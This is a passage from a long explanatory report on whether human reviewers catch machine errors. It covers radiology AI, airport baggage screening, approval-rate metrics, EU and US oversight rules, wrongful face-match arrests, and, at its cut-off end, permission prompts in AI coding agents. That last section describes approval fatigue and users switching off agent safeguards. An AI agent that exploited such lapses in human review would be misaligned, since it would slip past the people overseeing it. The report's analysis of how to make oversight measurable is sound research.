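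A second experiment, published in 2026, varied how many times a radiologist had reviewed a CT scan. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes nearly 300 mock jurors who judged the radiologist for missing a brain bleed that caused irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after reviewing the scan once, compared with 53% after reviewing it twice. With about 150 jurors in each group, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

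AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether a second look would also protect a radiologist when the AI itself misses the abnormality. Neither experiment involved a real jury, which would hear both sides' experts and discuss the case before deciding. Both experiments dealt with missed findings, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm into an unnecessary biopsy.

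Hospitals could learn from the second experiment that a second look might catch more errors if the radiologist takes the first one seriously. But a hospital that wants only legal protection could misuse this finding, because two hurried looks and a note in the record could be enough to provide it.

### A reason to agree with the machine

If real juries think like these participants, a radiologist has a selfish reason to agree with the AI, whichever way it leans. The signal detection formula for the best criterion can show roughly how strong that reason is. For the radiologist, the cost of a wrong no includes blame. If blame multiplies that cost by m, the radiologist's best criterion changes by:

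−ln(m) ÷ d′

Suppose a radiologist has a d′ of 2.15 and would otherwise be neutral (c = 0). If dismissing a correct mark is twice as bad for the radiologist as missing the same cancer without AI, then m is 2 and the criterion falls to −0.32. The radiologist now confirms 92% of the marked cancers instead of 86%, but rejects only 77% of the wrong marks instead of 86%.

When the AI finds nothing, the effect reverses. Suppose radiologists get half as much blame for missing a cancer if the AI missed it too. The criterion then rises to 0.32, and the radiologist finds 77%, rather than 86%, of the cancers that the AI missed. These amounts of blame are invented and show only the direction and rough size of the effect.

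Being more willing to order further tests when the software marks an image may suit many patients, who would accept an extra test to avoid a missed cancer. Requiring stronger evidence when an image is unmarked is harder to defend, because an overlooked cancer harms the patient just as much when the software missed it too. It would also make the British readers' problem worse, since the absence of an AI mark would make them feel legally safer as well as reassure them.

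Nobody has shown that radiologists shift their judgements for this reason. Doctors may not know what mock jurors think, and most care more about finding cancer than about winning a lawsuit. The pressure may also discourage them from using the AI. Lawton and colleagues expect that many clinicians would turn it off if they carried the risk of using it. They also warn that a clinician who can't find out why the AI erred can learn little from the error except to stop trusting the AI.

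### Whether liability keeps reviewers careful

There is a serious argument for continuing to hold the clinician liable. A radiologist who will answer for a missed cancer has more reason to look hard at the image than one who can blame the developer. If personal liability makes people check the machine, removing it could weaken that check.

Experiments on automation bias give this some support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, had people do a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong instructions less often, than the others did.

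In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Those pilots may have been more careful to begin with, so the finding doesn't show that an organisation can make people feel accountable by assigning blame.

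Dratsch also recommends accountability. According to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the mammography experiment, Dratsch thinks users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. The experiment didn't test this claim.

Malpractice liability differs from the accountability in these experiments. Participants in the flight task answered for accuracy, so wrongly agreeing with the aid counted against them as much as wrongly disagreeing, whereas mock jurors punished disagreement more. The participants also had other instruments that showed when the aid was wrong, so extra effort helped them catch its errors. A clinician who can't check an insulin recommendation against anything may worry more without catching more errors. Finally, the participants answered for their performance soon afterwards, while a lawsuit may come years later, and only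 if a patient suffers harm and sues.

A hospital could create the kind of accountability used in the experiments without a lawsuit. It could mix images with known answers into the ordinary workload, including cancers that the AI missed, and discuss the results with each radiologist. Pesapane suggests that radiologists write one line whenever they overrule the AI or accept its reading over their own, so that after a year the department knows where the tool fails. The department would still need the test images, because that record would miss cases where both the radiologist and the AI were wrong.

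Developers would also have to bear some of the cost. Lawton and colleagues discuss a proposal for insurance that would pool the risk between clinicians and software companies. If premiums rose with a product's error rate, the company would have a reason to measure and reduce it. Publishing the rate would help the radiologist decide how far to trust a mark, and would also help the radiologist if the case reached a jury.

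## Airport baggage screening and rare threats

Many airports mix X-ray images with known answers into baggage screeners' ordinary work, as hospitals could do for radiologists. A screener looks at each image for a few seconds and decides whether to let the bag through. Letting a bag through is like approving a machine's proposal, so the share of threats that a screener finds corresponds to the catch rate. The main difficulty is that almost every bag is harmless.

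### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the best-known demonstration. Volunteers searched pictures somewhat like X-rays of baggage and reported whether each contained a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

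Fleck and Mitroff found much the same in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). Ten adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a saw, among blurred grey pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. The table also gives sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c), calculated from the group averages.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
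| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Participants could tell tools from other objects equally well at every prevalence level, but wanted more evidence before reporting a tool (a higher criterion) when tools were rare. A baggage screener with a higher criterion lets more bags through. Each row includes fewer than ten false alarms, so these values are rough. But *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the criterion a lot and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat too high.

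Raising the criterion makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The formula then gives a best criterion of 0 when half of the pictures contain a tool and ln(98 ÷ 2) ÷ 3.7, or about 1.05, when 2% do. Participants raised theirs by about 0.8. But missing a bomb is far worse than searching a harmless suitcase. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion at 2% is 0 again, and a screener who has become stricter about reporting threats is making a serious mistake.

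People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. After a long run of pictures with no target, they get used to answering "nothing there" and may give up before finding a target that is present. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* show that people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer.

A better machine would still reduce the number of errors that get through, even if the reviewer's misses rose as they do in the table. If the share of wrong proposals fell from 10% to 2% and the reviewer's misses rose from 19% to 31%, the reviewer would pass about 6 wrong proposals of every 1,000 proposals instead of 19.

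### Hasty keystrokes or unseen targets

Fleck and Mitroff thought that participants had seen many of the targets they failed to report. They gave ten other participants a key that let them reverse their previous answer. When 2% of the pictures contained a tool, these participants at first missed 27% of the tools, but only 10% after corrections. They had apparently noticed many of the tools just after pressing the wrong key. With corrections, the miss rates at the three levels were 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

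Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity does not affect errors when people can correct themselves. That is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people, especially as the corrected miss rate still more than doubled from the most common targets to the rarer ones. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with the paper *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*.

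More recent eye-tracking evidence also suggests that haste can't explain all the misses. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 32 students to look for two rare letters among 24 similar shapes. In the ordinary block of trials, the students missed about 32% of the letters. In about 18% of the pictures that contained a letter, they never looked directly at it, which accounts for more than half of the misses. A correction key would probably fix few of those misses.

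Both kinds of error may matter at an airport. Fleck and Mitroff note that screeners spend about three to five seconds on a bag, while radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. They recommend letting screeners rewind the conveyor belt. A short delay before an approved action takes effect would give someone approving requests on a screen the same chance to correct a mistake.

### What happens to trained screeners

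Caruso and colleagues cite several studies in which professional screeners and radiologists also missed more targets when targets were rare. Their own analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the effect may be smaller on the job than in laboratory studies. The shift in criterion was larger when researchers told participants after every picture whether they had been right, and screeners rarely learn whether an ordinary bag was safe.

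The rarity of each particular item also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed data from a game in which players search bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a reviewer's good record with common threats is weak evidence that they will catch unusual ones.

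Telling people to try harder seems to do little. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect. Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one increased the number of rare targets found. For that remedy, the researchers inserted short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms.

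As another remedy, researchers asked people which object looked most like the target, instead of whether the target was there, and the prevalence effect disappeared. But with this method people pick out an object in every bag, and someone has to decide whether it is actually the target. When a later study added that decision, the effect came back.

### Threat image projection

Threat image projection works a little like Wolfe's bursts, but spreads the test items through the day. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener reports it, a message immediately explains that it was a test. The software records each screener's hits and misses and so measures their catch rate for planted threats. Under EU rules, many airports stop screeners who score too low from working until they have retrained and passed a test, according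 to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Field evidence that the system improves detection is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports with the system than at those without it. The two groups of airports may have differed in other ways, and the US government keeps its own performance data secret.

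Becker and colleagues provide better evidence that planted items can help, though they tested students searching for letters rather than screeners searching for guns. In one experiment, each of two letters appeared in 10% of the ordinary pictures. The researchers mixed in 50 test pictures, 80% of them containing one letter and 20% the other. Students' detection of the more frequently planted letter in ordinary pictures rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. In an earlier experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the test pictures did not improve.

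This may be because the test items drew students' eyes towards shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, as the eye-tracking data showed. The effect is similar to attentional tunnelling but milder. Screeners at an airport that mostly plants pistols may therefore get better at finding pistols but not at finding an unfamiliar bomb. Becker and colleagues think that planting a varied set of weapons might help screeners notice weapons in general, but nobody has established this.

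The planted images also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from their own airport. About 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a suitcase or other bag. Screeners at that airport found 88% of planted threats overall. If flaws made some planted threats easier to spot, the detection rate for well-hidden real ones is probably lower.

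An organisation also has to collect the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that airports' reports of these scores to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) were incomplete in every year from 2009 to 2014. The TSA later analysed several months of data and concluded that the system was useful for keeping screeners vigilant but didn't provide the right information for designing their training.

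### Tests with undercover passengers

Covert tests check more of the process, because someone carries a real or simulated weapon through the checkpoint. The best-known results show high failure rates. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that TSA officers had failed 67 of 70 tests, according to officials briefed on the results. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) covered another round in 2017. Asked whether the failure rate was 80%, a source said that was "in the ballpark".

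The covert tests produced three catches in 70, or about 4%, compared with 88% for the planted images at the European airport. These tests covered the whole checkpoint, so the gap doesn't show that screeners can't read X-rays. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the 2015 failures involved technology, procedures and human error. The testers were auditors with no special training. The prevalence effect may have contributed, but the published results can't show how much.

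The 2015 tests also included screeners working with Automated Target Recognition, software that looks for suspicious objects on passengers' bodies (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). To protect privacy, it hides the passenger's image and highlights any suspicious spot on a generic outline. Even an alert officer looking at that outline can't see an object the software has missed. The detailed results are secret, so the public doesn't know how many of the failures began with the software.

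An officer has to resolve each alarm the software raises, and can fail to do so for reasons other than inattention. Roering, a TSA manager, told the Senate in *Oversight of the Transportation Security Administration* (2015) that some officers hesitated to touch passengers' sensitive body parts. Roering had also played the passenger in a few tests with hidden weapon parts or simulated explosives, and the officer found them every time. These tests are too few to outweigh the 70 tests, but they suggest that careful officers could find such items.

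Managers also had a stronger reason to keep the queue short than to find weapons. According to Roering, waiting times came first on the daily dashboard, while no performance measure used the results of the local detection tests. An officer who failed a local test received basic retraining, and some officers might never face a covert test. Retraining officers would not by itself change the managers' incentive.

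The TSA's own covert tests had shown officers performing better, but GAO reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated these results were probably overstated. In a later review, GAO recommended that the TSA examine what affected the ["covertness and consistency"](#) of tests by local officials.

### What an approval rate can't show

Suppose an approver sees 1,000 requests, of which 2 are harmful. The table compares four invented reviewers.

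| Reviewer | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, makes no mistakes | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Careful, slightly too strict | 2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses five at random | Almost always 0 | Almost always 5 | 99.5% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the one who reads nothing differ by only 0.2 percentage points. The reviewer who refuses five requests at random has a lower approval rate than the perfect one, but only about a 1% chance of stopping any harmful request. A manager who took a few refusals as a sign of care would prefer this reviewer to the perfect one. A very high approval rate among people supervising AI agents could likewise reflect either careful review or no review at all.

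With e as the share of harmful requests, k as the catch rate and s as the share of harmless requests refused:

approval rate = 1 − (e × k) − (1 − e) × s

When 0.2% of requests are harmful (e = 0.002), refusing all of them instead of none (raising k from 0 to 1) lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. Refusing 0.5% of harmless requests instead of none (raising s from 0 to 0.5%) lowers it by about 0.5 points. The approval rate is therefore a better measure of how often the reviewer refuses harmless requests than of how many harmful ones get through.

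An organisation can't reliably measure how well a reviewer catches harmful requests by waiting for real ones. With only two harmful requests to judge by, a reviewer who catches half of all harmful requests would still stop both a quarter of the time. If one request in 500 is harmful, it would take about 25,000 requests to collect 50 harmful ones, and the organisation might never find out about those the reviewer approved.

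Now suppose the organisation adds 20 harmful test requests to the 1,000. If one reviewer stops 18 of them, their true catch rate for requests like these is probably between 70% and 97%, while a reviewer who stops 2 probably has a rate between 3% and 30%. The test clearly separates the two reviewers, even though they could approve almost the same share of real requests. The organisation also has to count refusals of harmless requests.

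The tests also raise the share of requests that are harmful from 0.2% to about 2.2%, so the prevalence effect should weaken and the reviewer may catch more real ones while the tests continue. If the organisation tests for a month and then stops, the measured rate may overstate the catch rate in the months that follow.

The airport evidence also suggests that the test requests should look like real requests and cover many kinds of harm, including new ones, and that someone outside the reviewer's team should write and schedule them. The system must block every test request, even when the reviewer approves it, so that a failed test does no damage.

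## Laws that require a human decision

Airports plant test threats because approval records alone can't show whether a screener is alert. Few laws that require a human check also require evidence that the reviewer is alert. Three of the best-known rules set no minimum catch rate for the reviewer: Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the EU's main privacy law), and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons.

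### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and the identification of people by their faces. The company that supplies the system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
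- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The second ability is unusual because few laws name a psychological bias. But the Act requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not help much. In Warden and colleagues' study, students caught few of the wrong arrows despite a warning.

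Most of the list describes what an overseer could do. A radiologist who can override the software and knows about automation bias may still miss most of the cancers that the software missed. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether the oversight works. An experiment is needed to show whether people press a stop button at the right time, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

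Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for a face caught on camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this rule by citing the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

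However, the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a wrong match can lead to someone losing their freedom. Article 26 of the Act bars police from basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on a match from recorded images, but it does not specify how much other evidence they need.

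None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
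| AI in regulated products, or safety parts of them | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A police force that installs a face-matching system in 2027 could have until August 2030 to comply.

The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

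### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent.

The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole. If a bank employee signs every refusal that the software recommends, the bank can say that a person decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA.

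SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

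In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected that argument. First, the word "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Second, SCHUFA produced the score automatically. Third, the score affected OQ significantly, because lenders "draw strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that a low score led a bank to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore itself an automated decision, and the GDPR prohibited it unless one of the exceptions applied.

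The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, these rules would not require SCHUFA to explain the logic of its score, and the bank couldn't explain that logic because it didn't know it.

The ruling depends heavily on how lenders use the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that lenders' refusals were nearly automatic. An agency whose customers often depart from its scores might get a different result.

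This makes the reviewer's behaviour legally important, which Article 14 mostly doesn't do. But reviewers can have a high rate of agreement, like a high approval rate, whether they review carefully or not at all. The test is better for deciding who should have rights against the score than for judging the quality of the human review.

Those rights include asking for a person to intervene, giving one's own point of view and contesting the decision. The person who intervenes may learn something that was missing from the software's data, such as that a debt on file belongs to somebody else with the same name.

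The EU may still change Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would stop the article from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states then moved back towards the existing wording. Barczentewicz (2026) describes a May draft in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that restored the "right not to be subject" and with it the prohibition in principle. Barczentewicz, who wanted a more permissive reform, complains that the draft left the details to privacy regulators. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own.

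### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, training and established procedures for each system.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service explains that the term is flexible and that human judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander who decides when, where and why to use a weapon may satisfy the requirement without approving each target. This flexibility is useful because a crew defending a ship against many missiles can't examine each one. But it makes the requirement almost as vague as the "positive human control" once required of Patriot crews.

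The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons. It therefore seems not to cover software that only recommends targets to a planner, as Maven reportedly did before the strike on the Minab school, even though the recommendation may lead to an attack.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The 90 days ended in early September, so the 2023 text should be treated as under revision.

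The Senate Armed Services Committee put the phrase about human judgement into its draft defence bill for 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the draft would also require systems to leave "ultimate human responsibility" with commanders and operators. If Congress passed the bill, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting its policy.

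The bill also covers the use of AI to plan attacks, so it might apply to software like Maven. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't explain what the human judgement would involve.

A reviewer who agrees with the machine every time shows how much the three rules differ:

| Rule | What it asks for | Would a reviewer who always agrees be enough? |
|---|---|---|
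| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that people are able to understand, doubt, override and stop | Possibly, if they had a real ability to disagree |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by automation alone, outside the exceptions | Probably not, if the machine's output settles the result |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon designed to allow "appropriate" human judgement | Unclear, because nobody has defined the term |

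### How police confirm a face match

Face matching in American policing shows what can happen when a rule requires confirmation but doesn't specify how to do it. Police start with a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, and software compares it with a large collection of mugshots or driving licence photos. The software returns a list of similar faces, and an examiner may choose one to send to the detective. Police policies commonly call the result a lead that officers must confirm before arresting anyone.

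Robert Williams's case is the best known. In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and a search of the security video produced an old licence photo of Williams. The report sent to the detectives warned that it was "not a positive identification" and was not grounds for an arrest. The police then showed six photos to a security contractor, who picked Williams but had only seen the thief in the same video. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

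Newspapers and court filings document similar arrests. The authorities eventually dropped all five of these cases.

| Person arrested | How police confirmed the match | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | A witness picked Oliver from a set of photos | Oliver had tattooed arms and the person in the video did not |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020 | A contractor who had seen only the video picked Williams | Williams had posted a video while driving home at about the time of the theft |
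| Randal Reid, Georgia, 2022 | A judge approved a warrant that attributed the identification to a "credible source" | Reid had never been to Louisiana, where the thefts took place |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The robbery victim picked Woodruff from a set of photos that included an old mugshot | Woodruff was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams, New York, 2025 | The victim picked Williams from a set of photos | Williams was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described |

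A person confirmed the match in every case. In Reid's case, the judge had the authority to refuse but didn't know that the "credible source" was software.

The photo line-ups failed for a less obvious reason. The software searches a huge collection for the face most like the one in the picture. If the culprit isn't in the collection, it will find an innocent person who looks similar. A witness who then picks the most similar face in a line-up is repeating the software's test, and is likely to make the same mistake.

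A little arithmetic shows how much this weakens the check:

odds after the line-up = odds before × (chance of picking the suspect if guilty ÷ chance of picking the suspect if innocent)

Suppose the software's lead has a 50% chance of being right, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In a fair line-up of six, where an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the others do, the witness might pick that suspect one time in six. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance of guilt then rises to 78%. But if software chose the suspect for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick an innocent suspect half the time, and a pick would raise the chance of guilt to only 55%.

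Phone records differ from evidence based on appearance because they don't depend on what someone looks like. To use invented figures, if phone records place 95% of guilty suspects near the crime but only 5% of innocent ones, a record placing a suspect there raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 95%.

The AI Act may require a second person to compare the faces, but this would help only if that person were good at it. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on candidate lists like those used to screen passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system daily did no better. Specially trained examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The Act's requirement for "competence" could therefore matter more than the one for two people.

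Nobody knows how often American police catch a wrong face match, because public records don't include the total number of searches or the leads that detectives rejected. In the Washington Post investigation *Arrested by AI*, MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025) reported that 15 police departments had arrested people identified by face matching without independent evidence linking them to the crime. They counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The true number could be higher, because some wrongly arrested people may have pleaded guilty or never learned that police had used the software.

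Detroit changed its rules in 2024 when it settled Williams's lawsuit. Its police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent evidence first. This rule is much better than "confirm the lead" because it specifies what counts as confirmation.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks the usual rules for human oversight are flawed from the start. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could depart from the machine's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

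Green's first objection is that people can't do the job these policies give them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often can't tell the two apart. Explanations and training don't reliably solve the problem.

The second objection is that if people can't correct the tool's errors, a promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may be held liable for the tool's errors.

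In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from a secret commercial formula that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The court required written warnings about the formula's limits and said that the score could not determine the sentence. It relied on judges to give the score the right weight, but it had no measurements showing that they could.

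Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and decide whether to approve it. A police department that wanted to use face matching could test its confirmation procedure on old cases with known culprits, including some searches with the culprit's photo removed from the collection. If witnesses and detectives confirmed half of the wrong matches, the department would have to find a better procedure or do without the software.

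The evidence as a whole doesn't support the broad claim that people can't oversee algorithms. The rested sonar operators caught about 73% of wrong cues, and Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. But performance varies so much between tasks that lawmakers can't assume a good or bad result, which strengthens the case for testing.

A fair test would also compare the new procedure with the old one, because witnesses picked out innocent people long before police had face-matching software. If an agency had to prove that its oversight was nearly perfect, it might keep an older, untested method that made more mistakes.

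### What the human is there to do

Green mostly judges oversight by whether it improves decisions. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), three law professors, argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers put people into automated systems for many reasons and often fail to say which. The paper distinguishes nine roles for these people.

Two of these roles concern performance. A person in a corrective role fixes errors, biases or decisions that don't suit an unusual situation, while one in a resilience role takes over or shuts the system down in an emergency. Other roles concern the people affected. A human can give reasons for a decision, protect someone's dignity, or help them use the system. A human can also be there to take responsibility, slow the process down, preserve a human's job, or serve as a sign that someone is paying attention.

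The oversight roles need different people and conditions. Someone who has to stop a runaway system needs a fast alarm and a working switch. Someone who has to explain a refused loan needs to know the reasons and have time to discuss them. A person whose job is to slow decisions down fails if their manager rewards speed, even if they catch every error.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price therefore want lawmakers to state the human's role and then regulate the whole system so that the person can perform that role.

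The three rules emphasise different roles. Article 14 mainly describes corrective and resilience roles. Article 22 gives more weight to reasons and dignity, since it lets people put their case to a human. The Pentagon's phrase could cover several roles, and it doesn't specify what level of judgement is appropriate for each. In the face-matching cases, policies gave detectives a corrective role without ensuring that they had the independent evidence needed to correct errors.

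### Why a person may matter even without better accuracy

The best reply to Green appeals to these other roles. Even if a bank's loan officers are no more accurate than its software, an applicant may want a named person who can hear an explanation, understand an unusual circumstance and answer for the result. Many people would care whether they were refused by someone who had listened to them or on the basis of a score alone.

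An appeal can also improve accuracy when the first review doesn't. If k is the reviewer's catch rate, a the share of the remaining wrongly treated people who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed, then:

share of wrong decisions that stand = (1 − k) × (1 − a × r)

A weak reviewer who catches 10% of errors lets 90% through. If half of the people affected by those remaining errors appeal and 80% of them win, the share of errors left uncorrected falls to 54%. Appeals work because applicants bring new information and have a strong reason to look for the mistake. They don't help people who never learn that a machine was involved or who don't have time to complain.

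Robert Williams did get to speak to someone. During questioning, he held the picture of the thief next to his own face and told the detectives it wasn't him. By his account, one of them remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The police still kept him in custody for several more hours. Someone had listened and apparently understood the error, but that did little for his dignity while he was still detained.

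The reply therefore supports requiring a human who can change the outcome, and it is stronger when the decision can be reconsidered later. A bank can reconsider a refused loan. Police can release someone they have wrongly arrested, though they can't undo the time spent in a cell. A person whom software has put on a list of military targets has no chance to appeal before the strike, so the reviewer's accuracy matters far more.

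## Permission prompts for AI agents

Software companies have built confirmation steps into AI agents without being legally required to. A coding agent can carry out hundreds of file changes and commands in one session, with the same access to the computer as its user. The software asks the user for permission before some of these actions. Researchers tested this safeguard in several ways in 2026 and found that people approved many requests they should have refused.

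### What the user sees

The main parts of an agent of this kind are a language model, which writes the next action as text, and a surrounding program called the harness, which performs the action and passes the result back to the model. This cycle repeats until the task ends, and the harness can pause before any action to ask the user for permission.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six widely used harnesses and found that they request permission at different points. In the versions examined, Anthropic's Claude Code asked before changing a file in the user's project, while OpenAI's Codex changed project files without asking. Outside the project folder, Google's Gemini tool blocked access and the Cursor agent allowed it.

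The prompt usually shows the text of the proposed command. The user can approve it once, refuse it, or tell the harness to stop asking about commands of that kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes asking about every file change and command as a safe default, but one that prevents users from starting a large task and walking away.

### How approval becomes a habit

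Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). As with baggage screeners, these rates alone don't show how carefully users review the prompts.

Habit is a likely explanation, given other figures in the August article. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they are willing to refuse. About 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

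Approval fatigue is the decline in people's scrutiny of requests as they receive more of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and heard many descriptions of this fatigue. One practitioner said they had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a run of similar requests. Another described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the agent's work and shipping it once it passed a test. A third complained about having to click something every ten seconds.

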